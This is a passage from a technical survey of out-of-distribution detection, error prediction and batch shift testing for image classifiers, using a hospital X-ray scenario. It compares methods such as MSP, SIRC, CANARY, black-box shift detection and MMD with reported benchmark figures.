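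In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test, using 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Because these images passed ImageNet's original checks, they look much more like the reference data than images from other collections do. The researchers tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, with a simple head on the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3.

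Error rates were not always high in the same study. On EVA-02, the best detector for each dataset accepted only 1.2% of iNaturalist plant images and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD images. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user must choose the detector without seeing the OOD data. EVA-02 had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues saw a similar jump in performance for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Broad training helps most when it includes data similar to the later OOD data.

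### Replies and independent evidence

Balachandran describes the gap between a supervised oracle and ordinary detectors as a signal that is "decodable but not detectable". Across 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents, the oracle, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels, reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. The best ordinary detector was 0.001 behind on SVHN and usually 0.02 to 0.10 behind when the OOD data resembled the reference data. The largest gap was 0.287, for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

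These results support the objection but suggest that its importance varies greatly with the shift. The comparison is also imperfect, because the supervised classifier used 77 measurements of how a model responds when parts of it are switched off, while some of the ordinary detectors used the model's usual representation. In one setting, Mahalanobis distance on that representation beat the supervised classifier, 0.940 to 0.918.

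Balachandran also warns that a mistake in the test data can look like a fundamental failure. One document detector had an AUROC of 0.326 because memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, were in both the model's training data and the detector's reference data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of image datasets found no such leak, so this mistake is unlikely to explain most published failures. However, the audit did not cover large ImageNet tests.

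*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds that AUROC depends on both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test. A low AUROC on one OOD dataset is therefore weak evidence of how the same measure would perform on another.

### When the likely shifts are known

A developer who can collect examples of a likely shift can approximate the oracle. Suppose the hospital plans to buy a new scanner and can get a few hundred images from it in advance. The hospital can train a linear classifier to separate the representations of these images from those of its current images. With balanced training data, the classifier's estimated odds approximate the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). In the 768-direction example, this could raise the AUROC from 0.56 to nearly 0.98.

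Such a detector detects only shifts that resemble the examples it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They conclude that an extra class works only when its examples represent the inputs the model will receive later.

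Outlier exposure has the same limitation. It keeps the original classes but trains the model to give every class equal probability on a set of OOD images. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most datasets of unfamiliar classes but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes. A hospital that wants its model to keep working on the new scanner should therefore train a separate detector on frozen representations, because training it cannot change the model's diagnoses.

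For image–text models, prompts for unwanted classes can replace example images. NegLabel, which Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, scores an image as

s(x) = A / (A + B)

Here A is the sum of exp(cosine/0.01) over the known class names, and B is the same sum over the unwanted names. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with A standing in for familiar inputs and B for OOD inputs. Suppose the photograph of the Denison barb has a cosine of 0.27 with "electric ray". If the closest unwanted name has a cosine of 0.22 and the other names contribute almost nothing, the score is 0.99 and the detector accepts the image. If the unwanted names include "Denison barb", with a cosine of 0.30, the score falls to 0.05.

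The table gives the average FPR@95 on the 655 images for eight image–text models.

| Unwanted names | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None, using the best output score for each model | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words far from the known classes | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the OOD images | 13.8% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the representation is good enough and the list of names is limiting performance. The last row is an oracle, because no developer would know all 522 correct names in advance. But the improvement from 74.6% to 58.6% required only a guess about which kinds of objects would likely cause confusion.

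Developers usually know about some shifts and not others. Hofmann and colleagues recommend detectors that improve smoothly as they get more OOD examples. A simpler option is to run a classifier for the expected shifts alongside a general distance for the rest. If the hospital sets each to flag 2.5% of familiar images, the two together will flag at most 5% of them.

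## Predicting wrong answers and combining the two signals

A hospital may care more about whether a diagnosis is wrong than about whether the X-ray is unusual. If the hospital can rank a model's diagnoses by their chance of error, it can let the model handle the cases with the lowest chance and pass the rest to a radiologist. A score that combines softmax output with distance from the reference data could improve this ranking, but only if the distance adds information about errors beyond what the softmax output provides.

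### Selective classification

In selective classification, the model answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

The earlier example with ten X-rays had six right answers and four wrong ones. Suppose the hospital accepts images in order, starting with the highest MSP or the smallest distance. An ideal ranking would put the six images with right answers first.

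| Images accepted | Risk, MSP | Risk, distance | Risk, ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The error that MSP lets in among the first six is the confident mistake, image J.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Over all ten steps, it is 0.149 for MSP, 0.335 for distance and 0.113 for the ideal ranking. AURC also falls when the classifier becomes more accurate, so researchers subtract the ideal ranking's AURC to compare rankings across classifiers. This leaves an excess AURC of 0.037 for MSP and 0.223 for distance.

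### A threshold with a guarantee

MSP accepted four X-rays without an error, but four images are weak evidence of a low error rate. With no errors among m accepted images, the exact 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). The bound is 53% for four images and first drops below 5% at 59.

*ShiftGuard* uses such bounds to choose thresholds for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It compares 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so each one must meet a much stricter confidence level. Certifying a risk below 5% then requires at least 171 accepted images with no errors.

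With 1,000 labelled images for calibration, entropy met the 5% target while accepting 84.8% of the test images, of which 2.05% were misclassified. A logistic regression on MSP, entropy and distance to the predicted class's centre accepted 80.6%, of which 2.21% were misclassified. With only 250 labelled images, neither the distance nor the three-signal combination yielded a threshold that could be certified.

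Adding the distance also made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.923 with MSP alone to 0.881 with the combination. In principle a regression can give an unhelpful signal no weight, but this one had only 76 errors to learn from, and it was fitted to estimate probabilities, not to rank images. All the test images were clean. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the calibration images, so a new scanner would invalidate it.

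### Why MSP became the baseline to beat

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores that separate research communities had rarely tested against one another. The comparison used six image datasets, including camera-trap photographs of animals and microscope slides of tissue. It covered ordinary images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes and entirely new classes. No score from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range. Those baselines were plain MSP and a version that averages softmax outputs over 50 passes with random units switched off (dropout).

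The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes, SVHN | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance was better only on some of the tests with new classes. For those tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the model misclassified, so ranking them badly did not lower a score's measured performance.

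They also found that comparing systems by AUROC alone can lead to choosing the wrong one. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict errors, had a better reported AUROC than the dropout baseline. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 was 67.0, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet. The hospital would have fewer undetected errors with dropout, even though ConfidNet was better at finding the errors its own classifier made.

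Rounding very confident MSPs to exactly 1 can make MSP look worse than it is. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers. A new score that beats MSP by a few points on such a model may do so only because of the rounding. Storing the logits in 64 bits avoids the problem, as does temperature scaling.

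The benchmark is older than many current scores, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found in a later comparison that softmax scores were the best at finding errors on familiar images.

### Why good OOD detectors can rank errors badly

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the pattern to how the two tasks group inputs. In OOD detection, a misclassified familiar image counts as normal, so a detector improves if it gives such images more confidence, which selective classification needs to avoid.

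On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, energy separated OOD images from correctly classified ones slightly better than MSP did, with an average AUROC of 0.921 versus 0.910 over nine datasets. But energy was worse at separating wrong from right answers on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.821 versus 0.904 for MSP. ViM reached 0.806 on this second task, and its residual alone scored 0.476, no better than chance.

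### Nineteen baselines under shift

Shin and Kim ran the most detailed recent test. They used five main models, all classifying ImageNet's 1,000 classes: ViT-B/16, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4. They tested each model on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 75 apply 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that fool classifiers, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions. They also used ObjectNet, a separately collected set of real photographs.

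The paper that proposes CANARY compares it with 19 existing scores. The table gives the error-detection AUROC for some of those scores. TrustScore compares an image's distance to its predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

| Score | ViT-B/16, 77 shifts | ConvNeXt-B, 77 shifts | ViT-B/16, ObjectNet | ConvNeXt-B, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
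| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.772 | 0.750 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.576 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.817 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| fDBD | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.791 |

Averaged over the 77 shifts, no representation score predicted wrong answers better than MSP on either model. Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on ViT-B/16, so images closer to the reference data were more often misclassified.

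However, the average mostly reflects artificial corruptions. On ObjectNet, Mahalanobis distance recovered to 0.800 on the same ViT-B/16, and relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on ConvNeXt-B. On ImageNet-R, fDBD reached 0.868 on ConvNeXt-B, compared with 0.837 for MSP. Representation scores can predict errors well on some natural shifts, but a developer would have to know in advance which score suits which model and shift.

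### When a distance adds nothing to MSP

A distance can predict errors reasonably well and still add little to MSP, because both can respond to the same change. For example, when an X-ray's representation moves from the centre of the pneumonia class towards the normal class, its distance from the pneumonia centre grows and its MSP falls.

Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy. To measure it on ViT-B/16, they varied three parts of a representation score: which directions it uses, how it computes distance, and whether it compares an image with the whole training set or only with the predicted class. On its own, the score depended most on the comparison group, which changed AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with MSP, that difference shrank to about 0.2 points.

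They argue that the remaining useful information lies in the residual outside the main subspace. In one supporting experiment, they varied the number of main directions removed before measuring distance. On Swin-B, removing up to 512 of the 1,024 directions changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.001. This suggests that the residual is enough, since keeping the main directions added almost nothing. It also means that the projection is optional and mainly saves storage.

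The comparison group still matters under natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, comparing an image with its predicted class improved the combined score on every model. Comparing it with the whole training set helped less, and on ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse than MSP. Classes with more varied residuals also tended to have more errors, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64 across six models, and a single global reference does not account for these differences between classes.

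Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found redundancy in a different kind of signal. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or a slight blur, and measured how stable the prediction was. If a change moves the logits by a vector Δ and alters the predicted label, then

z_1 − z_2 ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where z_1 and z_2 are the two largest original logits. The gap on the left is already available from the original output. Stability can add information only if images with the same gap move by different amounts depending on whether the answer is right. On clean images they barely did, and the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

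The stability score was worse than MSP on clean images in every model family. For frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The stability score did help when something had distorted the confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 at distinguishing deliberately altered images from clean ones, compared with 0.37 for MSP.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to keep MSP's ranking of familiar images while rejecting more OOD images. It combines MSP with a second score s, which should be low for unusual inputs. In one version, s is the negative length of ViM's residual:

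SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(s − a)/σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of s on familiar data, and a is the mean of s on that data minus 3σ. For an ordinary image, the second factor is about 1.05, so SIRC ranks the image almost exactly as MSP does. The factor grows rapidly only when s is very low.

An X-ray with an MSP of 0.95 ranks level with an ordinary image whose MSP is 0.90 if its s is three standard deviations below average, and below every ordinary image if its s is six standard deviations below. Because the formula multiplies by 1 − MSP, a low s does less to lower the ranking of extremely confident errors. An X-ray with an MSP of 0.9999 and an s six standard deviations below average still ranks level with an ordinary image whose MSP is 0.998.

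On the ResNet-50, adding the residual to MSP lowered the average share of OOD images accepted from 43.3% to 35.0%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified familiar images. The share accepted fell from 56.8% to 11.0% for images of random noise, but rose slightly, from 59.7% to 60.0%, for ImageNet classes similar to the training classes. The AUROC for detecting errors on familiar images fell by less than 0.002.

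SIRC also worked well when the second score was misleading. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone did worse than chance, but SIRC accepted 27.3% of the frames, close to the 26.5% that MSP accepted. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 44.6%, compared with 14.2% for energy alone.

### CANARY step by step

Shin and Kim based CANARY on their findings about redundancy. It needs labelled familiar images but no OOD examples, and it leaves the classifier unchanged.

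1. **Residual.** The developer keeps only the training images that the model classifies correctly, then finds their mean μ and the 512 directions in which their representations vary most. With these directions as the columns of V, the residual is r = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ). For ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions.
2. **Distance within the predicted class.** The developer stores the residuals separately for each class. If the model predicts pneumonia, the distance d runs from the new residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the stored pneumonia residuals.
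3. **Percentiles.** The score s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance than d. A similar calculation turns MSP into s_m, the image's percentile among the validation images' MSPs.
4. **Weighted logarithms.** The final score is S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. The developer chooses the weight w to maximise AUROC on clean validation images and keeps it fixed afterwards.

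The distance uses nearest neighbours because the distribution of the residuals varies between models. It is close to Gaussian in ViT-B/16 but has many more extreme values in Swin-B and the convolutional networks. When the residual was used alone, fitting a separate Gaussian to each class gave an AUROC of 0.748 on ViT-B/16, about the same as the 0.747 from nearest neighbours. On ConvNeXt-B, nearest neighbours did better, with 0.771 compared with 0.746 for the Gaussian.

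The weight w determines how far an unusual residual can lower an image's ranking. Suppose an X-ray's MSP is at the 60th percentile and its distance is larger than 99% of the validation distances, so s_m is 0.6 and s_r is 0.01. With w = 0.95, the X-ray ranks the same as an image with a typical residual (s_r = 0.5) and an MSP at the 49th percentile. With w = 0.70, the equivalent MSP is at the 11th percentile. If d exceeds every validation distance, s_r is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so in practice s_r needs a small minimum value.

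### How much CANARY improves on MSP

The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 shifts. The SIRC column uses the residual version.

| Model | MSP | SIRC | CANARY | CANARY's weight on MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 | 0.80 |
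| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

The gains were small. AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4. AURC, the error rate among accepted images averaged over all coverages, fell by 0.04 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and by 0.95 points on EfficientNet-B4. Among the main experiment's natural-image tests, the largest gain was on ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

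CANARY's main advantage is that it rarely does worse than MSP. It matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382 of the 385 combinations of model and shift. It matched or improved on MSP's AUROC in 379, and its worst AUROC loss was 0.0002. SIRC matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 289 combinations, and its worst AUROC loss was 0.039. The count of 382 is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the 385 tests use the same images with different corruptions. A weight of 0.95 keeps the ranking close to MSP's, which makes large losses unlikely but also limits the gains.

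Shin and Kim found larger gains on models where MSP was worse at detecting errors on clean images. A developer could therefore estimate the benefit before any shift occurs. They tested the pattern on two versions of ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same data. The version with a clean AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.08 percentage points under shift, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.42. The two versions were fine-tuned differently, which may also have changed their representations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of MSP's quality.

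Other scores sometimes beat CANARY outside the main experiment. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on corrupted images, CANARY raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.796, but fDBD reached 0.801. On DINOv2, a version of SIRC that uses the size of the features instead of the residual reached 0.855, compared with 0.854 for CANARY.

CANARY cannot detect an error when the representation is typical of the wrong class, for example when an X-ray of a collapsed lung has a representation just like those of pneumonia cases. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a signal from the original image or from the distance to the boundaries between classes.

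All of CANARY's results come from its own designers. They also tested SIRC in the same experiments, so SIRC has at least had an outside test, although from people presenting a competing method. That test used only images of ImageNet's own classes, so it did not measure how well SIRC rejects new classes, which is its main purpose.

### Filtering by position among training images

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) uses a simpler method, without MSP, that accepts a prediction only if at least N training images lie within a distance L of the new image in representation space. The representation comes from a separate model, such as DINOv2, so one set of stored vectors can serve many classifiers.

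They chose N and L using labelled images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes. They then evaluated the filter on the remaining ImageNet-V2 images and on ObjectNet. Their measure, normalised confidence gain, is the improvement in accuracy averaged over coverages from 10% to 100%, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

With DINOv2 representations, the gain for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2 was 0.446. The classifier was 67.6% accurate without filtering, so this gain corresponds to an average accuracy of about 82% on the accepted images. On ObjectNet, the image transformer DeiT-Base was 26.9% accurate without filtering and had a gain of 0.214, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 43%. The ObjectNet gain was uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across three groups of classes.

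The choice of representation made a large difference. DINOv2 outperformed its predecessor by 0.04 to 0.07 even when their vectors had the same length. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute this gap mainly to DINOv2's broader pretraining data. Combining several representation models did not beat the best single model.

A related distance score barely separated ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.587, yet filtering by distance still removed many errors on ImageNet-V2. A score can therefore help identify wrong answers within a dataset even when it is almost useless for detecting that the dataset has changed.

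These results do not show that the filter improves on softmax confidence, because the filtering experiment has no MSP baseline and only the filter's designers have reported results for it. The filter also uses a global reference that ignores the predicted class, and Shin and Kim found that such references can mislead under natural shifts. The filter is most clearly useful when a classifier returns only a label, because MSP is then unavailable.

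## Testing whether a batch of inputs has shifted

The class proportions in a batch can change even when every image in it looks ordinary. To detect this, a hospital, for example, must compare a week's images as a group with a reference sample. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls this "window-level" detection.

### An 80/20 batch with normal confidence

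Suppose a two-class model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 for every image it labels pneumonia and 0.05 for every image it labels normal. Suppose also that the average distance from an image to its class centre is the same for both classes.

| Measurement | Reference | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted as pneumonia | 50% | 80% |
| Average MSP | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average distance from nearest class centre | 1.0 | 1.0 |
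| Average probability of pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A threshold on MSP or distance flags the same share of images before and after the change, and averaging these scores over the batch doesn't help. The predicted labels reveal the change. If the usual rate of pneumonia predictions were still 50%, fewer than one in a billion batches of 100 images would contain 80 or more. In a batch of ten, eight or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the hospital could not conclude much.

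### Black-box shift detection

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposed testing a classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, so the distribution of images must have changed.

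Their method, black-box shift detection, rests on a short argument. Under class-prior shift, images within each class stay the same, so the model's error rates within each class stay the same too. Let q(y) be the new share of class y and ŷ the predicted class. The new share of each prediction is then

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

Suppose the model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly reports pneumonia in 10% of normal images. If π is the true share of images showing pneumonia, the predicted share is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π). A predicted share of 80% therefore implies a true share of 87.5%. Lipton and colleagues use the same calculation, with a matrix for more classes, to estimate the new class proportions without labels.

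The class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of the model's predictions have changed, provided that three conditions hold. Only the class proportions can differ between the original and new data, the original data must include every class, and the model's confusion matrix, the table of p(ŷ, y), must be invertible. A model that predicts pneumonia for half of the images in each class breaks the last condition, because its predictions stay at 50/50 however many patients have pneumonia.

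Other kinds of shift can also change the predictions. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of outputs, so a real difference in outputs always indicates some change in the inputs. But the inputs can change without affecting the outputs, for example when a new scanner is introduced and every output stays the same.

In the version that later studies use, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, the test compares all the softmax probabilities, one class at a time. For each class, let F(v) be the share of images whose probability for that class is at most v. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the reference and new curves:

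Z = max_v |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

In the 80/20 example, 50% of the reference images and 20% of the new ones have a pneumonia probability below 0.5, so Z is 0.30. The same test on MSP gives a Z of zero.

Testing C classes gives C chances of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction and report a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/C. With 2,000 reference images and 100 new ones, a single test requires a gap of about 0.14. The required gap rises to 0.16 for three classes and 0.24 for 1,000.

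With 1,000 classes, large changes in common classes are therefore still easy to detect, but changes in rare classes are hard to detect. If one class's share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, its gap is only about 0.001. A KS test with this correction would need more than five million new images to detect that reliably, even with an unlimited reference sample.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of representations without reducing them to class probabilities. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is

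κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points. For m reference vectors z_i and n new vectors z'_i, the estimate is

MMD² = (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} κ(z_i, z_j) + (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} κ(z'_i, z'_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} κ(z_i, z'_j)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average within the new sample, minus twice the average between them. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each sample and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.10.

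A permutation test shows whether an MMD² of 0.10 is larger than chance would produce. The hospital pools the two samples, randomly splits them into groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², repeating this many times. If ten of 1,000 random splits give an MMD² of 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

MMD can detect a change in proportions, but the signal may be weak. If the split between two classes moves from 50/50 to 80/20, each class's share changes by 0.3, and the underlying MMD² between the batches is exactly 0.3², or 9%, of the MMD² between the two classes. If each share changes by only 0.1, the figure is 1%. The same rule applies when the mix of scanners, or of male and female patients, changes, so the test works best when the representation separates the groups whose proportions change.

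### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

The hospital can also train a new classifier to tell reference images from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If the two samples are the same size and follow the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. Accuracy of 59% on 100 test images, or about 53% on 1,000, is evidence of a shift at the 5% significance level.

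A linear classifier can be enough to detect a large shift. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), one separated two collections of skin-lesion images, HAM10000 and PAD-UFES-20, with a balanced accuracy of 0.991 on frozen BiomedCLIP representations and 0.998 on ordinary CLIP. In BiomedCLIP, typical PAD-UFES-20 images were 5.5 times as far from the HAM10000 reference as new HAM10000 images were, measured by nearest-neighbour distance. In CLIP they were only 2.4 times as far, yet the two collections were no harder to separate.

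This kind of test can also help explain a shift, because the hospital can inspect the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample. But every new batch requires another round of training. *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*, by Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues, proposes a variant that classifies whole subsamples instead of single inputs.

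### Sample size, dimension and false alarms

More images make each test more sensitive, but adding dimensions can reduce sensitivity because, as with Mahalanobis distance, ordinary variation in hundreds of features can hide a shift in one of them. MMD reduces this noise by averaging over many pairs, but the hospital still needs more images to detect the shift than if it had measured only that feature.

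With large samples, the tests also detect differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference was harmless to the classifier, much as the shift in census data was harmless to the tabular models that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

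The usual 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A hospital that tests every week should expect two or three false alarms a year and, if the weeks are independent, has a 93% chance of at least one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves a normal range. Designers choose the range to detect real changes as soon as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a limit.

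Related images also cause false alarms if a test treats them as independent. A mammography exam usually contains four images of the same patient, so a batch of 400 images may represent only 100 patients. In their mammography tests, Roschewitz and colleagues therefore kept the images from each exam together when they sampled the data and when they shuffled it for the permutation test.

### Softmax outputs against early learned representations

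Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with simulated shifts that included noise, rotated images, adversarial changes and missing examples of one class. Their learned representations came from two autoencoders, one trained and one left with its random initial weights. Autoencoders are networks that compress an image, here to 32 numbers, and try to reconstruct it. The table shows the share of shifts that each test detected, by the number of new images.

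| Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on softmax probabilities | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

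KS tests on the softmax probabilities did best overall. Rabanser and colleagues considered this good news because anyone with a classifier already has these outputs. Tests on the predicted labels alone discarded useful information about the classifier's confidence.

A change in the class mix, made by removing some images of one class, was among the hardest shifts to detect. The softmax test detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% of the time with 1,000. Some of the changes were very small. If a class makes up 10% of the data, removing a tenth of its images lowers its share only to 9.1%, or from 100 to 91 images in 1,000, which is within normal variation.

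Batch tests were also weak when only a small share of the images had changed. With 1,000 images, the softmax test detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for single inputs may work better when few images have changed.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The autoencoders were small, and the untrained one often did better than the trained one, so the results provide little evidence of how well representations from a large pretrained model would detect shift.

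### Medical images need both tests

Testing outputs also worked better in early medical results. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, both black-box shift detection and a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected shifts in retinal images more accurately than MMD did.

Roschewitz and colleagues later compared KS tests on a diagnostic model's outputs with MMD on representations from several encoders, and found that the better test depends on the kind of shift. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. They created each shift by changing the proportions of diseases, scanners, source datasets or female patients in the test set, and repeated each test 200 times.

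The output test was best at detecting changes in disease prevalence. With 1,000 test images, the tests on representations detected fewer than half of these changes on average. The tests on representations did better on other changes. The output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women in the chest datasets. On mammograms from 250 exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

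The difference follows from what a diagnostic model learns. If the model gives similar pneumonia probabilities for men and women, a change in the sex ratio barely affects its outputs. Its representations can also be insensitive to sex. When the proportion of women in one chest dataset fell from 44% to 25%, neither the diagnostic model's encoder nor one trained on ImageNet labels detected the change, even with large test sets. Encoders trained without labels detected an average of 85% of sex-ratio changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The choice of encoder may therefore explain some of the disagreement with the earlier retinal study.

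Roschewitz and colleagues combine the two methods in a test called Duo. It runs one KS test for each class and one MMD test, then applies the Bonferroni correction to all C + 1 p-values. For the three-class X-ray model, each of the four tests would use a threshold of 1.25%. With 1,000 test images, Duo detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. False alarms stayed near 5% on most datasets but were more frequent on mammograms, where some classes are rare and small random samples can differ noticeably.

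They then try to identify the cause:

1. Estimate the disease prevalence in the new batch from the model's outputs.
2. Resample the reference data to have the same prevalence.
3. Compare the representations again. If the difference disappears, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
4. If it remains, compare the outputs again. If their earlier difference has now disappeared, both prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise, attribute the shift to the images alone.

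This procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images. It needs no new diagnoses, but it can mistake one cause of shift for another. A scanner that makes normal lungs look cloudy would raise the share of pneumonia predictions just as an outbreak would, so the estimated prevalence would be wrong. The tests used known attributes to create each shift, which makes the causes more distinct than they would be after a real move to another hospital.

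### SHIFT-JEV and class-prior shift in a stream

A recent test on language models shows that single-input scores can completely miss a change in proportions. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a news article, and return a probability for each option. Each simulated stream had 200 normal inputs, then 200 of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a shifted source.

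Most of their detectors use CUSUM, a running sum that accumulates small deviations. If u_t is a score for input t, scaled to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on normal data, a typical version is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + u_t − k)

Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when S reaches 9. If a new topic raises the average score to 2, the sum grows by about 1.5 per input and triggers the alarm after about six inputs. If the class proportions change but the average score stays at its old value, the sum does not tend to grow.

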